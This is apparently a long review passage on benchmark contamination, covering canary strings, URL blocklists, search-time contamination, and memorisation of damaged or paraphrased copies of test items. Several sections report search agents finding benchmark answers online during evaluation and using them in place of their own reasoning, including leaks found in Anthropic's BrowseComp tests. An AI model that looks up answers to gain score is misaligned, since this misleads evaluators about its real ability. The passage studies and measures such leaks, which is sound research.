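The checks described so far all depend on matching the benchmark's wording or meaning. Canary strings and blocklists are simpler protections that do not rely on the content of the questions. A canary string is a unique marker that benchmark developers put in their files so that others can filter those files out of training data. A blocklist is a list of web addresses that a crawler or search tool must skip. Both can work well on the original file, but a copy may contain the questions without the marker, or appear at an unlisted address.

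### BIG-bench's canary string

The best-known canary string belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022 that includes BIG-Bench Hard. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), each task contains the string, which is a GUID (globally unique identifier) of 32 hexadecimal digits in five hyphen-separated groups. Model developers are meant to search their training data for the string and discard every document that contains it. This takes much less work than indexing the n-grams of hundreds of tests, and it doesn't require a copy of the benchmark.

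*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a LessWrong post, says that pages discussing BIG-bench were also meant to carry its canary string. Many later benchmarks use strings that include BIG-bench's, so a developer who filters for the original also removes labelled benchmarks they have never heard of.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers know about them and act on them, and that they cannot stop a developer who wants to train on the test data.

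Auditors also use the string to test for memorisation. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible sequences of 32 hexadecimal digits, so a model that produces the right one has not guessed it. If the tester has turned off web search and left the string out of the prompt, the model must have learned it in training. The LessWrong post lists five models that have reproduced BIG-bench's string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

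If a model recites a benchmark's canary string, its training data included documents containing the string, but not necessarily the benchmark's questions, since the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. Failure to recite the string is even weaker evidence that the questions were absent. The string may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorise it, or the model may have been trained on copies of the questions without the string.

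### How a copy loses the string

Suppose the benchmark file with the tank question has a canary string in its header, and researchers copy the question and answer into their paper's appendix without the header. A filter that searches for the string will then keep the paper. The researchers could print the string as well, but any developer who respected it would discard the whole paper, including the methods and results.

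Repackaged datasets lose the string in a similar way, because a program that scrapes a table of questions may not collect the string in the header above it. Some people also remove the string themselves. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found third-party copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, on Hugging Face. Uploaders had cut the string from some of these copies, and many others lacked it too.

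GPQA's canary string has not kept the benchmark out of every model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of the main GPQA set with the correct answers, while the other three models reproduced none. Nobody has established whether Baidu trained on a copy with the string or one without it.

Text extraction can also break the string. A GUID is too long for many table columns, so it may run over two lines. A search for the exact string then fails if the extraction program keeps the line break, or if it deletes a hyphen that belongs to the string while rejoining words split at line ends.

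A developer can fix both problems by deleting spaces, line breaks and hyphens before comparing the 32 digits. This would not repair a misread digit or remove a stray line number. At the character error rate that Kocur measured on old Polish print, the chance of at least one error in the string is

1 − (1 − 0.0068)³² ≈ 20%

The rate for PDFs made on a computer should be far lower. Since the string is random, a filter could also accept partial matches. The last 12 digits would occur by chance only about 0.16 times in 46 terabytes of random hexadecimal digits, and real text contains far fewer such digits. Searching separately for the first 12 and last 12 digits would still find a string with any single error, because one error cannot damage both.

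Deduplication can also remove canary strings, although nobody seems to have measured this risk. If the string has its own paragraph in several hundred task files, a paragraph filter like C4's would keep it in one file and delete it from the others, leaving their questions unlabelled. When MinHash matches a labelled copy with an unlabelled one, the program may keep the unlabelled copy. Developers could avoid both problems by searching for the string before deduplication and discarding every document that matches a labelled one.

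### Filtering by string or by question

A string filter also removes pages that contain no benchmark questions, such as an article that explains canary strings and prints BIG-bench's as an example. The developer loses very little training data this way, since such pages must be a tiny part of any corpus.

Filtering by string and filtering by question therefore make different mistakes:

| Document | String filter | Question filter |
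|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark file | Removes it | Removes it if the benchmark is on the developer's list |
| Paper that quotes the tank question without the string | Keeps it | Removes it if enough of the wording is intact |
| Uploaded copy with the string cut out | Keeps it | Removes it if the benchmark is on the list |
| Labelled post with a model's reasoning but not the question | Removes it | Probably keeps it |
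| Article that only explains the string | Removes it | Keeps it |

LessWrong users disagreed about which filter is better after testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could recite the canary string. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, confirmed that Google does not filter by string and uses other methods to remove benchmarks. The post calls those methods weaker and says they would miss, for example, benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude, models' reasoning on benchmark problems, and a discussion among ornithologists about a benchmark question on hummingbirds.

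A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's filtering is stronger than a string filter because it looks for the questions themselves. It should therefore catch the reasoning and the hummingbird discussion with or without the string. The commenter conceded that the method is imperfect and said they would use both filters. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model, also favours using both.

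The hummingbird example is weak support for canary strings, because ornithologists would be unlikely to add one to their discussion. The first example is much stronger. A question filter protects only the benchmarks that the developer chooses to remove, which in *K2-Horizon* were 18 of the 208 searched. A string filter would also have removed copies of the others that carried the string. But the question filter is clearly better for papers that quote a few questions, because such papers seldom have a reason to print the string.

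Google's own documents partly support the commenter's account. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on the previous generation of models, describes n-gram matching and newer semantic-similarity and model-based checks. Google had already used n-gram matching for Gemini 1.5. All of these methods are based on content, and the passage does not mention canary strings. Google also reported results on private benchmarks to avoid relying on decontamination alone.

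Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, but no benchmark decontamination. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives much the same list. Both lists are short and general, so the omission does not mean that Google stopped decontaminating. Orr's statement and the recited string are better evidence that Google did not filter by string.

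The public summary describes two controls that depend on a page's web address. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and a setting called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Gemini's training data. A benchmark's developers can use these on their own site, but not on another site that hosts a paper quoting their questions.

The LessWrong post notes that Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters training data by canary string, yet Claude Opus 4.5 can recite the BIG-bench canary. This would happen if the filter searched only for exact matches and missed altered copies of the string, or if it never covered some source of training data.

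### Finding the test during the test

Search-time contamination occurs when a model with web search finds benchmark questions or answers online while it is being tested. Removing the benchmark from the training data does not prevent it. In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured it by testing three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). They recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if a source's address contained both "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name.

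| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA (four attempts per question) | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The researchers summarise this as about 3% of questions, which fits HLE but is too high for SimpleQA. Their test for HLE looked only for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", so a few matches could be accidental. The test would also miss any copy with an unrelated name.

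In some logs, the agent wrote that it had found the answer in a dataset, then used that answer instead of its own. On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. On GPQA, there was no such gap. These comparisons are weak because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

Han and colleagues therefore ran the contaminated questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence, because it compares the same questions with and without the site. The contaminated questions make up only 3.4% of HLE, so if the fall was 15 percentage points, it would lower a model's overall score by about half a point. That could still change the order of two closely matched models.

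In Han and colleagues' trials, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that those agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, the low retrieval rates depended on a technical limitation that may not last.

### Why blocking one site is not enough

Blocking Hugging Face for all the questions lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA modestly, while turning off search lowered them far more. Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without it. The researchers infer that other sites, including papers, blogs and mirrors, supply much of the useful evidence and perhaps some of the contamination. Much of that evidence could be legitimate, since search agents are meant to find relevant facts.

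They also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell below those with unrestricted search but remained well above those without search. Excluding later copies and discussions of the questions may explain the fall, but the date limit also excluded ordinary new pages. It also relied on dates that some pages lack.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, compared web addresses with the contents of the pages. They ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. They first looked for suspicious addresses in the search results, such as those of dataset hosts and exam-preparation sites, or those containing a benchmark's name. Then they had a language model judge whether the pages gave away the answer. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

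| Benchmark | Questions with a suspicious address | Questions with the answer retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74.5% | 24.3% |
| HLE (149 medical questions) | 48.3% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Medbullets | 31.9% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 29.8% | 7.7% |

A suspicious address does not reliably indicate that the agent has found the answer. Retrieving the answer itself had a large effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it retrieved the answer and 79% one step later.

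Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores on the HLE questions by up to 4%. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those without a suspicious address (20.8%). But the agent retrieved the answers to only three of the 149, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions or from leaks that the judge missed.

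Leakage in other agents depended heavily on the sources they searched. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but these leaks had little room to raise its score, which was 97% without search and 99% with it. Valyu, which seems to search selected sources such as the biomedical database PubMed, visited no such pages for the same 100 questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A list of approved sources therefore does not protect a benchmark made from those sources.

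Developers now use blocklists in their own tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes one for HLE that covers sites that might contain benchmark results, and gives Hugging Face's .com address as an example. Han and colleagues instead blocked the .co address, where Hugging Face hosts its datasets. The .com address is probably shorthand, but a blocklist with only that address would miss the dataset pages if it matched addresses literally.

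Anthropic updated its blocklist after finding leaks in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. An improved check flagged 11 questions that a group of agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Rerunning the questions is fairer, but some of the eight correct answers could have come from copies that the check missed.

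Auditors can also search the retrieved pages for the question, as Han and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues measured the longest unbroken match as a share of the question's length, but damaged text interrupts such matches, as it did in the corpus audits. An agent reads few enough pages that an auditor can use edit distance instead. Comparing the tank question with a 40,000-character paper takes about 13 million character comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

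A benchmark whose questions stay secret needs neither a canary string nor a blocklist. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners. The testing system uses cryptography to prevent the developer from using the questions to improve later models. Researchers who use such a benchmark would have to leave its questions out of their papers, including the appendices.

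## What models learn from altered copies

A copy that gets past all these filters distorts an audit only if the model learns something from it. In some experiments, researchers planted altered copies of a text in training data and measured how much the copies strengthened the model's memory of the original. In others, they planted test questions and measured the change in scores. None of these experiments used text with real extraction damage, so applying their results to papers takes some inference.

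### Counting a damaged copy in exact copies

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much fuzzy duplicates contribute to memorisation. They used Llama 2 7B to generate 200 sequences of 100 tokens, chose half at random, and inserted those into 100 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. Each chosen sequence appeared ten times in a book, once unchanged and nine times altered. They then trained an existing model on the books for one pass.

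They measured memorisation by membership inference. For each of the 200 sequences, they divided the trained model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text, by the loss of Llama 2 7B on the same text. This corrects for sequences that are easy for any model to predict. The AUC is the chance that this score ranks a random planted sequence and a random unplanted one in the right order. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

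An AUC depends heavily on the model and the training settings, so the researchers converted it into a number of exact copies. They trained the same model again with one exact copy of each sequence, then with two, and so on up to ten. This told them how many exact copies, ν, produce the same AUC as a set of n copies that includes altered ones. The worth of one altered copy is

ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

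Subtracting 1 from both numbers leaves out the exact copy that every set contains. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, an exact copy and nine copies with ten tokens replaced had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. That makes ρ = 5.36/9, or about 0.6. The averages over five runs were:

| Tokens replaced, of 100 | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
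| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 (only the exact copy remains) | 0.612 | 0 |

Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results to GPT-Neo. Across the four models, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 with 10% of the tokens replaced, and between 0.13 and 0.19 with 50% replaced. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore strengthen a model's memory of the original more than one exact copy. Using two other membership scores or different learning rates barely changed the values for GPT-Neo.

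Shilov and colleagues included an exact copy in every set, so they did not test what a model learns from damaged copies alone. This limits how well their results apply to contamination, because a decontamination filter tends to remove the clean copy of a benchmark question and leave the damaged ones.

### Replaced, inserted, missing and reordered tokens

For the table above, the researchers chose each replacement from the ten words that another language model, RoBERTa, rated most likely in that position, so the altered text still read fairly naturally. With ten replacements, ρ was 0.65 for these words but 0.54 for random tokens. Scanning errors and lost ligatures produce odd strings more often than plausible words, so the random-token results are probably the better guide to extraction damage. In those results, ρ fell from 0.73 with five tokens replaced to 0.34 with 20 and 0.29 with 25.

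Inserting tokens had less effect. The researchers split each sequence into 20-token pieces and put one random token between them, which gave a ρ of 0.83. With ten random tokens in each gap, ρ was still 0.70. The pieces alone account for part of this, since scattering them separately through the books gave 0.48. The rest must come from the model connecting pieces across the gaps. Even with a random token after every token of the original, ρ was 0.21.

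Shilov and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is responsible. This mechanism weighs how much each earlier token matters for predicting the next one, and training could lead it to give the inserted tokens little weight. They have not tested this explanation.

Changing the order did more damage at first. The researchers shuffled short pieces of each sequence and measured disorder as the share of token pairs whose order was reversed. With only 10% of pairs reversed, ρ fell to about 0.53, and it declined slowly after that. With 10-token pieces and half the pairs reversed, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same pieces were scattered through the books.

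The researchers also deleted tokens. Deleting them from the start or end of a sequence lowered ρ the least, since it leaves one long run intact. Deleting 20 evenly spaced tokens leaves runs of only about four tokens, but ρ was still 0.38. Almost none of the n-gram checks described earlier could find such a copy.

### Shared wording counts for more than shared meaning

Shilov and colleagues also had three language models paraphrase the planted sequences, and compared the results with the random replacements:

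| Altered copies | ρ | 4-grams shared with the original, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 8 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 29 |
| 20 random tokens substituted | 0.34 | 42 |
| 10 random tokens substituted | 0.54 | 65 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more to memorisation, but the best of them contributed no more than copies in which random tokens had replaced a fifth of the text. Sequences that were close to nonsense to begin with gave about the same values of ρ as normal ones. The researchers conclude that this kind of memory is mainly syntactic, meaning it depends on shared tokens rather than shared meaning.

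GPT-4o's paraphrases had the same ρ as the copies with 20 random tokens but shared fewer 4-grams with the original, so preserving the meaning may also contribute to memorisation. Larger models trained from scratch could behave differently.

If the finding holds here, a copy of the tank question missing the letters "fi" could strengthen a model's memory of the original more than a fluent paraphrase would, even though nobody could solve the damaged copy. An embedding search would then be best at finding the copies that add least to memorisation. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, however, semantic duplicates clearly raised scores.

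### What this suggests about damaged papers

The next table pairs faults in the tank question with the closest alterations in these experiments. The pairing is an inference, since nobody has measured ρ for text extracted from a PDF.

| Copy of the tank question | Closest experiment | ρ in that experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Tauk" for "tank" and 284 for 234 | 5% of tokens replaced at random | 0.73 |
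| "Fi" lost from four words | 5% to 10% replaced at random | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| Line number after every ten words | One random token after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Another column's text after every seven words | Ten random tokens after every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| Columns merged with their lines out of order | 10-token pieces shuffled, half the pairs reversed | 0.44 |

The line numbers are the most striking case because they break every 13-gram in the question, but 0.83 is probably too high for them. The pieces in the experiment were 20 tokens long, or about 15 words, so they were longer than the ten words between line numbers and a 13-gram search would have found them. A number such as 415 can also take more than one token. Even so, the numbered copy could easily have more than half the effect of an exact copy.

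Merged columns count as insertion if the question's lines stay in order, but are closer to shuffling if lines or table cells change places. The seven-word pieces are about nine tokens long, so the true value for the interleaved copy may be nearer to the 0.31 for scattered 10-token pieces than to 0.70. The foreign text is also ordinary prose, which may disrupt memorisation more or less than random tokens would.

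Suppose a corpus holds one clean copy of the question, two with line numbers worth 0.7 each, and two with merged columns worth 0.4 each. Their combined effect is that of

1 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.2 exact copies

A 13-gram search would find only one of the five.

These results come from small models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, and from synthetic text. The models were trained in a short continuation of pretraining, in which the planted copies made up about 1.1% of the tokens (100 sequences × 10 copies × 100 tokens, out of 8.8 million). A paper's share of a modern corpus is far smaller. Because ρ measures an altered copy's effect relative to that of an exact copy, if an exact copy leaves almost no trace in a large model, an altered copy with a ρ of 0.7 leaves even less.

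The effect on completion tests was weaker. Shilov and colleagues prompted two of the models with the first 50 tokens of each sequence and compared the output with the true continuation, using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training copies | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten exact | 0.175 | 0.308 |
| One exact, nine with 10% replaced | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| One exact, nine with 50% replaced | 0.062 | 0.073 |
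| One exact | 0.062 | 0.059 |

The researchers write that altered copies kept these scores significantly above those for a single exact copy. This holds for lightly altered copies, but when half the tokens were replaced, the smaller model did no better than with one exact copy. Exact reproduction was rare throughout. With ten exact copies, one model completed four of the 100 sequences perfectly and the other completed five.

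### Near-copies in a deduplicated corpus

To see how common fuzzy duplicates are in real training data, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers made it from RedPajama by removing documents whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to another document was above 0.8, which cut the data by about half. The researchers picked 100 sequences, each 100 tokens long, that still occurred about 1,000 times each. They then looked for near-copies of these sequences, measuring edit distance in tokens. They searched 5% of the corpus, which took four days on 80 processors, and scaled up the results to the whole corpus.

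Besides its 1,000 exact copies, each sequence had on average about 3,000 near-copies within an edit distance of 10, about 4,000 within 14, and over 20,000 within 50. If each near-copy within a distance of 14 is worth at least 0.6 of an exact copy, as the experiments suggest, together they are equivalent to at least 2,400 exact copies, which is more than the 1,000 the sequence actually had.

The researchers estimate that removing repeated 50-token strings would still leave about 2,500 near-copies per sequence within a distance of 20 and 6,000 within a distance of 30.

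They also planted some of these real near-copies in the books and repeated the memorisation test. The value of ρ was 0.71 for distances up to 10, 0.67 for distances of 21 to 30, and 0.32 for distances of 41 to 50. The 0.67 is well above the 0.40 for 25 scattered replacements, possibly because real differences tend to cluster, for example where a template has a different name, and so leave longer runs of text intact.

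These counts are a poor guide to research papers because the researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated text, such as software licences and Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow one template. They did not expect a random sequence to have many near-copies. A paper with five or ten copies is very different from the text they studied.

### Early experiments on test scores

A model can memorise a test item without getting better at answering it, so the effect on scores has to be tested separately. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. It added to the training data either the text of the test items alone or the text with the prompts and answers, and trained each version three times.

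| Test | Nothing added | Text only | Text and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, judging sentiment (accuracy) | 48.3% | 54.9% | 51.0% |
| MMLU (accuracy) | 22.9% | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the answer) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN news (overlap with the reference summary) | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |

Including answers helped more than text alone on SQuAD and the news summaries. The MMLU and SST-2 results are hard to interpret because the model was too weak for those tests. Random guessing gives 25% on MMLU, and answering "positive" every time would give about 56% on SST-2, better than any of the three versions. A larger model of 774 million parameters, trained with 60 copies of each item, gained one percentage point on MMLU, from 22.9% to 23.9%.

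On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose until the items had appeared about ten times and then declined. At 20 copies, some scores were lower than the uncontaminated model's. The overlap scores for summaries, however, kept rising. The researchers caution that the decline may not occur with other datasets and corpora.

A less prominent result from the same work matters more for damaged copies. The researchers sorted the SQuAD questions with Llama 2's rule and compared the scores of each group. The groups were the same for the contaminated and uncontaminated models, so the labels evidently did not reflect the planted copies. An auditor whose search misses every damaged copy is in much the same position. Planting the test set raised the score on "clean" questions from 9.1 to 9.9 and on "dirty" ones from 9.2 to 10.2. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so an auditor who relied on it would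 have concluded that contamination had no effect.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, added a control that the earlier experiment lacked. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large on altered test items and then fine-tuned it on ordinary training examples. For comparison, they trained other models on different items from the same dataset, altered in the same way. Only the difference between the two can come from having seen the test itself. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on SQuAD and on the Children's Book Test (CBT), which has multiple-choice questions about passages from children's books:

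| Form of the added items | SQuAD, test items | SQuAD, other items | CBT, test items | CBT, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.4 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Answers written by GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
| Passage removed | 38.8 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Answer options added (SQuAD) or wrong ones removed (CBT) | 48.1 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.0 |

Without any added items, the model scored 41.8% on SQuAD and 19.4% on CBT. Adding the unchanged SQuAD test items raised the SQuAD score by 11.6 points, but adding other SQuAD items raised it nearly as much. The test items themselves therefore account for only 0.9 points, about one standard deviation between runs. On CBT, the test items account for 7.9 points.

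Palavalli and colleagues call the second row "noised" data and warn that such contamination inflates scores. The noise consists of fluent alternative answers, not misread letters or broken lines. The third row is closer to what a paper might contain, since papers often quote a question and answer without the long passage they refer to. Relative to the control, this form of contamination lowered the SQuAD score by 5.8 points and raised the CBT score by 5.7.

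The same study also put the summary before the document in three summarisation datasets, as a badly extracted table might put an answer before its question. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations, the score was 26.4 with test items and 26.2 with other items, which is no real difference. All these results come from one small model that saw the items late in training, when memorisation is usually strongest.

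### Test items planted in the Hubble models

The Hubble models are larger. Wei and colleagues trained eight main models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without planted text. They randomly chose the number of copies of each item to plant, which could be zero. The planted text, which included book passages and biographies, totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

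The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. The 8-billion-parameter models also needed fewer copies than the smaller ones to show a measurable effect. Membership inference on planted MMLU questions gives an idea of the scale. These are the AUCs for the models trained on 500 billion tokens, using a score based on the loss alone:

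| Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nobody has tested whether ρ carries over to these models. If it does, eight damaged copies, each equivalent to half an exact copy, would leave about as much trace as four exact copies. This trace would be barely detectable in the smaller model and weakly detectable in the larger one.

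On test items that were not planted in the training data, the contaminated models generally scored no better than the uncontaminated ones. They made small gains on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on some versions of HellaSwag, but scored worse on WinoGrande.

WinoGrande also offers indirect evidence about altered copies. It consists of pairs of nearly identical items with opposite answers. In a made-up example, "The jug did not fit in the cupboard because the ___ was too tall", changing "tall" to "low" changes the answer from the jug to the cupboard. The researchers planted only one item of each pair. The models did worse on the other item than on unrelated items they had never seen, probably because they carried the remembered answer over to the slightly different wording, where it was wrong. If extraction damages a word of the tank question but leaves the answer of 27 intact, the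 same effect should help the model on the original.

An accidental result on another test, ELLie, also suggests that models learn from near-copies. ELLie checks whether a model can fill in what an incomplete sentence leaves unsaid. The uncontaminated models got almost nothing right, but the contaminated ones got more than half right even on items that the researchers hadn't planted in the training data. Wei and colleagues traced this to items that share their first sentence and differ only in the second, so the training data contained near-copies of the unplanted items. Some of the gain could also come from learning the answer format.

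Paraphrases did not have this effect on MMLU. The researchers trained two models on reworded versions of the questions, with a new rewording for each repetition, and both models scored at chance on the originals. This fits the finding that shared wording matters most. But the uncontaminated 8-billion-parameter model scored only 28% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens, so it may have been too weak to connect a reworded question with the original. The same two models did learn from paraphrased biographies. When given only a person's name, the larger model recalled personal details better than a model trained on many exact copies.

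The forgetting of early text mentioned at the start affected even text with 256 copies, and began once the model had seen the last copy. A model may likewise forget papers from the long pretraining phase unless further copies keep appearing. Damaged copies that deduplication misses could supply that repetition. In the audit of problems based on arXiv papers, leaving out the flagged items changed no score by as much as a point, but the audit was too weak to show whether damaged copies have this effect.

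## Errors that copies cause in memorisation audits

A memorisation auditor needs to know which texts the training data contained, how often each appeared, and in what wording. Damaged copies can mislead the auditor on all three. An auditor who searches the corpus for a paper's clean text may conclude that the paper was absent, or occurred only once, when the model had learned from several other versions of it.

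### Completing text after its removal

If a model completes a long passage word for word, the obvious explanation is that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, checked this by removing such passages and training the models again:

1. They trained models of four sizes on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu.
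2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, prompted each model with 25 of them, and kept the passages for which it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages.
3. They deleted every 50-token stretch of training data that shared a run of n tokens with any of these passages.
4. They trained new models from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the completion test.

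With n set to 50, the filter deletes only exact copies. At lower values, it also deletes partial matches. The table gives the share of the original completions that the new models still produced.

| Parameters | n = 50 | n = 20 | n = 10 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
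| 2.8 billion | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The strictest filter deleted about 31% of the training text, so developers could hardly use it. The 10-gram filter deleted less than 2% and worked nearly as well.

Near-copies explain many of the completions that survived the exact filter. One of the deleted passages quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, but the data still contained versions with a missing comma or an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public". Other passages came from templates, such as a genealogy site's pages about surnames, which are identical except for the name. Because the search took so much computation, the researchers looked for near-copies of only a few randomly chosen passages, and they found near-copies of every one.

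The stricter filters removed most of the near-copies, and the remaining completions were increasingly text that a model could predict without memorising it, such as the ten times table, the alphabet or a list of consecutive dates. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model seemed to have composed a removed passage creatively.

If a model can complete a passage, that is weak evidence that its training data contained one exact text, but it can be strong evidence that the data contained some version of it. If a model receives the first sentence of the tank question and writes the rest, it must have learned from a copy, because it could not guess the nine minutes, the cracked fitting and the 234 litres. That copy could have been in the arXiv source, a PDF with line numbers or the benchmark file. Any of these counts as contamination, so a contamination auditor doesn't need to know which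 it was. But a publisher trying to prove that a developer used its edition of a paper would need the model to reproduce wording that only that edition has.

An auditor with access to the corpus can make the opposite mistake, attributing a model's recitation of a question to generalisation because a 13-gram search found no match. The models trained on deduplicated data, described earlier, also completed some passages whose exact repeats had been removed. A search that allows for changed words is the obvious next step in such cases.

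Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can reproduce a clean text after training only on damaged copies, which the mosaic-memory experiments did not test. They took recent passages of about 250 tokens, almost certainly new to the models, and made 2,000 altered versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, in different places each time. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed the original word for word. Many models could also complete the original after training on versions with letters randomly switched between capitals and lower case. They mostly could not when the passage was cut into 25-token chunks surrounded by random tokens.

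A paper in a pretraining corpus might have five damaged copies instead of the 2,000 in the experiment, and those copies may share the same faults. If every copy came from a tool that drops the letters "fi", none would contain the word "five", and the model would have to infer it from "ve litres per minute". The experiment still suggests that copies from several tools are more useful to a model than the same number from one tool, because text that is damaged in one copy is then likely to be correct in another.

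### Counting repetitions

Researchers often study memorisation by plotting how many passages a model completes against how often those passages occur in the training data. Carlini and colleagues, for example, grouped passages by their number of exact repeats. Counting only exact repeats gives a misleading curve if the passages also have altered copies.

In an earlier version of the mosaic-memory work, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how common such copies are in the Pile. They used the part of the corpus without copyright restrictions, about 80% of the total, and sampled 2,000 sequences of 100 tokens that occurred between 32 and 1,024 times. They then looked for sequences of the same length with a few tokens replaced:

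- Almost 15% of the sampled sequences had at least one copy with a single token replaced.
- Almost 30% had at least one copy with up to four tokens replaced.
- For 10%, these fuzzy copies outnumbered the exact ones.

These figures are lower bounds. To save computing time, Shilov and colleagues searched for fuzzy copies only among sequences that occurred at least twice. They also ignored copies with inserted or missing tokens. Both limits matter for papers because a damaged extraction may well be the only one with its errors, and line numbers and lost letters usually change the number of tokens. The search would have missed most of the damaged copies of the tank question.

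To illustrate the effect on the curve, suppose that a model's chance of completing a passage rises by 1 percentage point with each exact copy and by 0.75 points with each fuzzy copy. The ratio of 0.75 is close to ρ for sequences with 5% of their tokens replaced.

| Passage | Exact copies | Fuzzy copies | Equivalent in exact copies | Chance of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question quoted in a paper | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4% |
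| Paragraph from a news story | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Software licence | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70% |

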